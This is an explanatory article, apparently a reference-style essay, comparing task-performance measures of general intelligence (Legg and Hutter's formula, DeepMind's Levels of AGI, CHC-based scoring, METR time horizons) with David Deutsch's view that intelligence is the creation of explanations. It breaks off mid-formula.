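# Task Performance or the Creation of Explanations: Two Measures of General Intelligence and What They Imply for AI Risk

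## What the dispute is about

General intelligence is the broad mental ability that people attribute to humans and that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long tried to give machines. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Everyone in the debate agrees that humans have general intelligence, but researchers disagree about what it is. Some look at how many kinds of task a system performs, and how well. Others, most famously the physicist David Deutsch, hold that it is the ability to create new explanations and that no score on tasks measures it. The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies have begun to tie safety precautions to measurements of what their systems can do.

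Two imagined systems illustrate the dispute. The first, the broad performer, does most paid mental work, such as bookkeeping, programming, drafting contracts and answering customers, at the level of a competent professional. It never originates a theory, and when a job calls for an idea about how something works, it uses one that people have already published. The second, the narrow theorist, works in a single science, such as immunology. Every few months it produces a theory that no immunologist had thought of, and a good share of these theories survive the experiments people run to refute them. But it would probably fail to book a train or add up a restaurant bill.

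Which of them is more intelligent? An employer would choose the broad performer, while a prize committee would be more interested in the narrow theorist. The more intelligent system may not be the more dangerous one. Thousands of copies of the broad performer could commit fraud or break into computers using only known methods. The narrow theorist could do little harm by itself, but it might show someone how to evade the immune system in a way no one has prepared a defence against. It is also unclear whether both systems are possible. If paid mental work sometimes requires a new explanation, a system that never creates one will eventually do the work badly.

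### Tasks and explanations

In this debate, a task is a piece of work for which someone can state what counts as success, such as translating a page, winning a game or finding the fault in a program. Breadth of performance is the range of kinds of task a system can do, as distinct from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow device. By contrast, the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate.

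An explanation accounts for what people observe in terms of its cause, which they usually do not observe. People often predict well without one. The owner of an old car may notice that it won't start on damp mornings, and learn to tell from the weather when to leave early for the bus, without knowing why the rule holds. A mechanic finds that the insulation on the ignition leads has cracked, so moisture lets the current leak away before it reaches the spark plugs. The owner and the mechanic make the same predictions about damp mornings, but the mechanic's explanation also covers cases the owner has never met. It implies that hosing down the engine on a dry afternoon will cause the same problem, and that new leads will fix it.

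The two of them would get equal marks on a test that consisted only of damp and dry mornings. Much of the dispute is a larger version of the argument that could follow from this result. Someone who favours measuring intelligence by tasks can say that the test was too short, and that adding the hosepipe would separate the two. Someone on Deutsch's side can answer that the examiner thought of the hosepipe only because he or she already had the explanation.

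### Definition, test and trigger

People use a "measure of intelligence" in three ways, and they often switch between them when arguing about AGI. As a definition, it specifies what intelligence is. As a test, it detects intelligence or estimates how much of it a system has. As a trigger, it determines when to act, for instance by delaying a release or tightening security.

A condition can be a good trigger for an alarm and still be a poor definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the trigger's two conditions. Overall AI capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. AI's automation of that research, rather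 than more computing power or other inputs, must also plausibly account for the difference. An alarm at that point is sensible because faster progress leaves people less time to check each new system before the next arrives.

The same rule would not work as a definition of intelligence, because it describes the pace of research, which depends on chips, staff and how hard the remaining problems are. If Anthropic moved a model from its laboratory to a hospital, the model would stop speeding up AI research without becoming any less intelligent. The rule also doesn't specify how the speed-up comes about. The broad performer could cause it by writing code constantly without having any new ideas, and so could a narrow theorist whose one science was machine learning.

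The opposite mistake is to define intelligence by the test used to measure it. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) cite the remark as a warning about circularity. Anyone who accepts it as a definition can no longer ask whether the tests measure the right thing. But Deutsch's critics can fairly complain that a definition may be correct and still not tell an examiner how to test for intelligence.

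### From Turing's game to seventy definitions

The mathematician Alan Turing started the field's habit of using a test instead of a definition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to holding an opinion poll, he argued, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

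Turing also recognised that a machine might think so differently from a human that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. So losing the game proves little, although playing it well can count in a machine's favour. The narrow theorist would lose within minutes, but that might reasonably not matter to an immunologist reading its latest theory.

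In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They thought the variety was partly superficial, since many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words. They used the most common features to write their own definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It doesn't mention learning or understanding, which Legg and Hutter regarded as implicit because they enable an agent to succeed.

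Deutsch's side disagrees with them about that last step. If understanding matters only as a means to success, a system that succeeded without understanding anything would lack no part of intelligence. Some of the alternatives in the collection are old. One entry equates intelligence with "doing well at a broad range of tasks", and another, from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, calls it "the capacity to acquire capacity". None of the entries defines intelligence by the creation of explanations. R. W. Young's perhaps comes closest, defining it as a faculty for perceiving order in a situation that had seemed disordered.

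### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The leading systems are now language models that work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and writing and running programs as they go. The non-profit evaluator METR rates them by time horizon, the time that humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability (Fithian 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). On METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The systems have also helped to settle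 mathematical questions that no one had been able to answer. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He made it with Claude and published no human-readable paper, only some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Performance is weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmark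 scores were 33 and 41 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google observe in their own offices (Naam 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Even so, the systems are speeding up the development of their successors. METR's investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the gain (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

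### Who holds what

People who agree on that record still disagree about whether it amounts to general intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, had been using the same model and told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

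More evidence about Astra would not necessarily lead Goertzel and Brockman to agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three prominent ways of defining AGI and concludes that they are three different quantities, not better and worse estimates of the same one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute the problem to the word "intelligence". They argue that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly praises it, so any definition includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. That may well be true, but it does not make all definitions equally good, and most people who propose one believe they are describing something real.

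The most widely used measure is task performance, which rates a system by how many kinds of task it performs and how well. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale of this sort, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The broad performer nearly meets the charter's definition, while the narrow theorist falls far short of it.

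François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposes measuring learning efficiency instead of performance, meaning how little experience a system needs to become skilled at something new. Either imagined system's result by this standard would depend on how much training went into it, which its description doesn't specify.

Deutsch, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that a system has general intelligence if it can create new explanations without a fixed limit. The broad performer clearly fails this explanation measure, however much work it does. The narrow theorist is harder to classify because it creates explanations, but only in immunology.

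## Measuring intelligence by how many tasks a system performs

People can check performance without first agreeing on what understanding is. Two accountants who disagree about whether a program understands tax law can still agree on whether it completed a return correctly. A measure of performance also leaves open how a system does its work. A definition that required neurons, logical rules or consciousness would exclude some machines before anyone had tried them, perhaps including the most capable. Finally, what a system does affects other people regardless of what goes on inside it, so a bank loses the same ten million pounds to an automated fraud whether or not the program understood banking.

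This is a strong case, and it helps explain why the measure is popular. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to count and how to combine the results.

### Every task a computer could set

The most ambitious answer is to count them all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their one-sentence definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The agent acts in an environment, μ, such as a game, an exam or a job. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the player should always guess one. If the coins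 are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It never exceeds 1, because Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1. The usual alternative is to multiply rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay, but then someone has to choose the factor. For example, with a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty moves ahead.

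K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

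The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter took this as a sign that people already regard using the razor as intelligent.

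The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. The narrow theorist would presumably do about as badly as Deep Blue. The broad performer would do better, though perhaps less well than its employer expects, since most computable environments are nothing like paid work and nobody has published any ideas about them.

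It is less clear how well a human would do. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. But a measure that ranked humans well below a simple algorithm would probably not be measuring general intelligence, since humans are the one agreed example of it.

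Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. There are also infinitely many environments, so an examiner can only test a system on a sample of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", which means roughly that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, though nobody can tell how close it is. They then developed an approximation for practical use.

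Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition. They compared it with the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed every test on the list. They argued that it is better to define the concept properly and keep improving the tests. The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks, because developers can train a system to pass them.

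More seriously, complexity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter consider small for any reasonable choice. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of ten bits can change the weight by a factor of about a thousand, which might well reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. The preference for simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

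Legg and Hutter have since become less insistent on counting every computable task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, uses the formula as theoretical background, not as a literal score. It allows that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. It also points out that the formula describes performance over a whole lifetime, including the time spent learning. The fair comparison is therefore with a learning algorithm, not with a model whose training has finished.

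### Percentiles and paid work

Other measures start from human interests. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates a system's performance relative to humans separately from its breadth, or generality. Generality covers only the tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The two ratings are not independent, because a system that looks general at a low threshold may look narrow at a high one.

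*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a competent system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An expert system performs at the 90th percentile, a virtuoso at the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso, but as narrow AI because it plays only the board game Go. The general systems of 2024 reached only Emerging AGI, the level below competent. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI matches what most people had previously meant by "AGI".

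One of the scale's principles is to judge systems by their capabilities and not their processes, so a system can reach a given level without thinking as humans do or having any inner experience. The broad performer would qualify as Competent AGI, or come very close, even though all its theories came from others. The narrow theorist would be an expert or a virtuoso in one field, like AlphaGo. Someone who thinks this ranks the two in the wrong order disagrees with the principle, and better data on either system would not resolve the disagreement.

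The scale has been harder to apply than to describe. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, says that existing efforts do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

OpenAI's charter uses the standard of "most economically valuable work", which largely lets the economy determine which tasks count. This is appealing because wages already show what people will pay others to do, so no committee has to decide what matters. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and these would give different answers. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children. And if machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation loses much of its economic value, and the work that remains valuable tends to be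 whatever machines still do badly. A system could therefore keep improving and never reach "most", unless someone fixed the list of work at a particular date.

Economic value can also come from something that isn't intelligent. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can create billions of dollars of value without general intelligence. Profit would also be an odd measure of a person's intelligence, although it may be a sensible basis for a contract between two companies.

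### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by giving people many different tests and grouping together those on which the same people tended to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it, award up to ten points for each and add up the points. They assessed two OpenAI models:

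| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system is very strong in some abilities and markedly weak in others. Their memory tests cover ordinary tasks, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a draft novel discussed yesterday. The scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the systems of December 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues thought at the time of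 publication that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

This measure also gives little weight to creating explanations, which is what Deutsch cares about most. The closest ability it tests is induction, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as discovering the underlying principles or rules that determine how a phenomenon behaves. Induction is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth four points out of a hundred. A system with no capacity for induction could therefore score 96 per cent, assuming it could do everything else without it. Deutsch's side would say that the assumption is false, but the scoring doesn't depend on whether it is.

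Hendrycks and colleagues depart in one respect from the principle of judging capabilities and not processes. They want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and they are wary of what they call "capability contortions", where a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no long-term memory may reread an entire collection of documents each time someone asks a question, and a model that misremembers facts may look them up. An employer could reasonably ask why this matters, since an assistant who writes everything in a notebook may be more dependable than one who relies on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, though, an examiner who looked only at results would find the weakness by setting a long enough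 task.

A bigger dispute is about adding the scores together. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 90, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0. With the arithmetic mean, excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. That is reasonable for exam marks, but less so for abilities that depend on one another, since a system that retains nothing new cannot apply its mathematics to a project that lasts a month. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

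But the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If nine of ten scores are 100, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 lifts the mean from 0 to 63, and raising it from 1 to 100 adds only 37 more. It is hard to believe that the first hundredth of an ability is worth more than the rest combined.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two. The method uses a family of averages, each of which raises the scores to some power p, takes their mean and then reverses the power. When p is 1 the result is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. When p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published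 total.)

The rescoring makes GPT-5 look further from 100, but it also makes recent progress look faster, since GPT-5 now scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 instead of about twice. The exact figures deserve little weight. A single zero would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but a number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10. Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but this is weak support because the two scales have no common unit.

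### Long tasks and easy tasks

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of averaging abilities by placing tasks on a single scale, how long they take a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how it is calculated. Researchers time human experts on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent, or another level they choose. If a model completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and hardly any forty-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. This figure measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

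Unlike a percentage, this scale has no maximum, but any given set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a limit. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had been doubling about every 196 days, and reported that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not perform, so it needed harder ones. By November, using new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

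This is remarkable progress, mostly in one kind of work. METR designed the original suite to capture skills used in research and software engineering, so a horizon of 27 hours does not directly measure the ability to teach a class or run a warehouse. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. METR's weaker results on judgement are consistent with this explanation. Naam argues that the already large gap between benchmarks and everyday work inside AI companies is still growing.

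A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many jobs, such as running a payroll. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined how reliably models perform tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, making 544 in all. They then measured how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

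On a single try, the best five models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Under the stricter rule, which required a correct answer every time, they averaged 85.8 per cent. This rule also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on one try, but 29 points behind under the stricter rule. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much more with symbols than with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision questions.

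These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original question once. On the questions they kept, people averaged 90.8 per cent correct, which was lower than the best models. Nobody asked the volunteers for sixteen correct answers in a row, but if their errors were random, they would have managed it only about a fifth of the time. Human errors probably aren't random, though. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people who got an everyday reasoning problem wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it a second time. It also found that changing a single word could cause similar errors in people and language models.

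The questions were also a biased sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They were looking for weak spots, and questions chosen this way can show whether weak spots exist but are a poor guide to how often users will meet them. Even so, the weak spots matter to anyone who measures intelligence by performance. The table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes one from the psychologist Gary Marcus, which requires a general intelligence to have reliability comparable to a human's. A system that can do a task but does not do it dependably falls short of that standard.

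### Whose tasks, and which humans

All of these measures involve choices that their titles don't mention. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side may use. These choices can decide the outcome. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked whether several families of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition did. The psychometric approach did not, even though the claim borrowed the phrase "well-educated adult" from it, and the economic approach was inconclusive without evidence that systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other people might score some cases differently.

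Choosing which humans to compare a system with is no easier than choosing the tasks. Levels of AGI uses percentiles of skilled adults, whereas OpenAI's charter refers simply to humans. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, but they say a score of 100 per cent represents someone highly proficient in every ability they test. Most graduates would score lower, so a machine could match a typical graduate, weaknesses included, and still not count as AGI.

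Humans also become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent machine at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. To keep the standard fixed, they compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem, using only the technology of 2010. They compare AGI with the median individual today.

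Someone who favours performance measures can accept all this without giving them up. People choose what to measure in other fields too. A decathlon combines ten events under a scoring table that someone wrote, and a different table would sometimes produce a different winner, but people don't conclude that athletic ability isn't real. If the choices are public, critics can change the weights and see whether the result still holds. A system that outperformed another on every reasonable set of tasks would have a good claim to be more capable. This defence is weaker when an organisation with money at stake chooses both the tasks and the threshold. Aguilera Briones accepts that such a definition may still be correct, but argues that it is no more independent than a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

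### Human tests given to machines

Psychologists can learn something about a person from a short intelligence test because people who do well on one kind of test usually do fairly well on others. Legg and Hutter note that the scores are good predictors of later academic performance. An examiner who sees someone solve a hard logic problem doesn't need to check whether that person can count mugs.

An examiner testing a machine does need to check. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do better in the categories where people did worse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' worst categories, but people found them particularly easy. The deliberate search for questions that models fail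 may explain some of this pattern. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a person and a machine with the same mark in a logic exam will probably differ in what else they can do.

Personality tests provide a related example. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) examined whether individual questions relate to personality traits in language models as they do in people. The match was imperfect to varying degrees for five models, and the other four models' answers did not allow a usable comparison. In one set of questions, eight of the nine models always gave matching answers to different wordings, whereas people did so about 85 per cent of the time. These results show that a machine can complete a human questionnaire without the result meaning what it would mean for a human, but they don't show that ability tests fail in the same way, because personality is not ability.

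An examiner would not be impressed by a human candidate who had memorised last year's answers, but may not know that a language model has trained on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and testing models on similar but distinct ones. They also define the abilities they test by describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that evaluators can use new material. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private.

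Defenders of performance measures can reasonably reply that evaluators can test directly for whatever matters. A hospital that wants a system to read scans can try it on thousands of scans, without assuming that its score on a logic exam means what a radiologist's would. Defenders can also point out that machine abilities do correlate with one another to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a variety of AI systems' capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. A broad test can therefore rank models fairly well, even if it compares them less well with people.

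Both answers work best for tasks that someone has already thought to include. The word "general" is supposed to cover other tasks too, including ones that nobody has imagined yet and so can't test directly. Predicting how a system will do on those requires some reason to think that the abilities it has shown will carry over. For humans, more than a century of test results provides such a reason. The record for machines is much shorter, and Kelly and colleagues found that a model could fail one version of a question even when it answered three close variants correctly every time.

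## Measuring intelligence by the creation of explanations

Deutsch and those who agree with him hold that the ability to guess at causes and then criticise the guesses makes intelligence general. For example, a bookkeeper who receives a kind of invoice that nobody planned for might guess that the supplier has merged with another firm. The company register would show a merger, and if it doesn't, she has to think of another explanation. If Deutsch is right, this ability explains how people cope with tasks that no examiner has thought of, and people use the same ability to explain an odd invoice and the orbit of Mercury.

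### Guesses that go beyond the data

The idea comes from Karl Popper's account of science. Popper argued against induction, the view that scientists collect observations and then generalise from them. The philosopher David Hume had already pointed out that a long run of sunrises doesn't guarantee another. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, adds that astronomers expect the sun to stop rising billions of years from now. They worked this out from a theory of what happens inside stars, and couldn't have learned it from any record of past sunrises.

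Popper's alternative was that theories begin as guesses, or conjectures, which people invent to solve a problem. They then use observation to try to show that a guess is wrong, and discard the ones that fail. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) gives the example of Anaxagoras, who suggested around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns, although nothing about a point of light in the night sky implies this. Popper also thought that people cannot observe without some theory in mind, because they need an idea of what matters to know where to look. But he left it to psychologists to find out how people come up with guesses, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to build a machine that does so.

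In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller went further and argued that evidence never gives a theory inductive support, even when it makes the theory more probable. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) relies on their result. Suppose, for example, that a coin is equally likely to have any bias. The chance of two heads in two tosses is then one in three, and it rises to two in three once the first toss has landed heads. Popper and Miller would split the claim "both tosses land heads" into two parts, "the first toss lands heads" and "if the first toss lands heads, so does the second". The first part is now certain, while the probability of the second has fallen from five in six to two in three. The whole rise therefore came from the first part, which only restates the evidence.

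A critic can answer that this result depends entirely on how they split the claim. The prediction that the second toss will land heads also goes beyond the evidence, and its probability has risen from a half to two thirds. This objection does not affect Thomas's broader point that the calculation could start only after someone had listed the possible biases and given each a weight. Adjusting the weights would never have produced the idea that the person tossing the coin was using a magnet.

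Deutsch applies Popper's account to all learning. His essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012) quotes Popper's remark that "there is no such thing as instruction from without". On this view, a pupil has to guess what a teacher means and then correct the guess, so even someone who learns an old theory has to create it again.

### The seasons, explained twice

Popper's account leaves open which guesses we should keep. *A new way to explain explanation*, a 2009 talk by Deutsch, starts with a Greek myth about the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that compels her to return to him every year. Each time she does, her mother, Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the land cold and barren.

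The myth is testable. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, and a Greek who visited Australia would have found that it doesn't. Deutsch concludes that testability doesn't distinguish science from myth. The myth's flaw is that its details have nothing to do with the seasons, so a storyteller can replace them at will. In Deutsch's own version, Persephone escapes and comes back each spring for revenge. She cools the underworld with spring air, and the heat she drives out rises to the surface and makes summer. This version fits the same observations and is equally testable, although much of it is the opposite of the original. A storyteller who learned about Australia's seasons could also have kept the original myth by adding that Demeter sends the heat away from herself into the other hemisphere.

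Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. A surface that slopes away from a source of heat warms up less, and the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing in the same direction. As the Earth orbits the sun, each hemisphere therefore leans towards it for half the year and away from it for the other half. Some of these details are supported by evidence unrelated to the seasons. If both hemispheres had winter at the same time, no small change could have saved the theory. Deutsch calls such an explanation hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining the facts.

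The tilt explains more than the seasons. With no further assumptions, it also accounts for how high the sun climbs at different times of year and for the midnight sun near the poles, and it implies that any other planet with a tilted axis will have seasons too. Deutsch calls this reach, an explanation's power to solve problems beyond the one it was made for. He thinks explanations that are hard to vary also have reach, because an explanation that nobody can adjust to suit one case has consequences in all the others.

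Prediction alone can appear to have reach. Habaraduwa describes how the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss used 22 observations from 1801 to work out where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after passing behind the sun's glare. Habaraduwa treats this as mere prediction, in contrast to Kepler's explanation of how planets move. But Gauss took the form of his equation from Kepler's laws, so his prediction got its reach from those laws. The line between description and explanation is also not always clear, since many physicists would say that Kepler only described the orbits and that Newton explained them.

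### How hard is hard to vary?

Most people who hear the two accounts of the seasons will agree about which is better, but the difference is hard to quantify. Elton distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much a theory can change while its predictions stay the same, as when one goddess replaces another. External variability is how much a theory has to change to fit new data. The myth does badly on internal variability because it can be changed in endless ways, and on external variability because adding a sentence about Demeter is enough to fit Australia's opposite seasons.

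Elton suggests a way to measure each kind of variability, but neither is practical. Measuring internal variability requires counting all the equally accurate versions of a model, and there is no easy way to do that. Measuring external variability requires the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data, which nobody can calculate, as with the complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula. Elton also points out that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. The comparison is therefore meaningful only if someone first decides which changes to allow.

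*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which is about explaining how neural networks work, offers a formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

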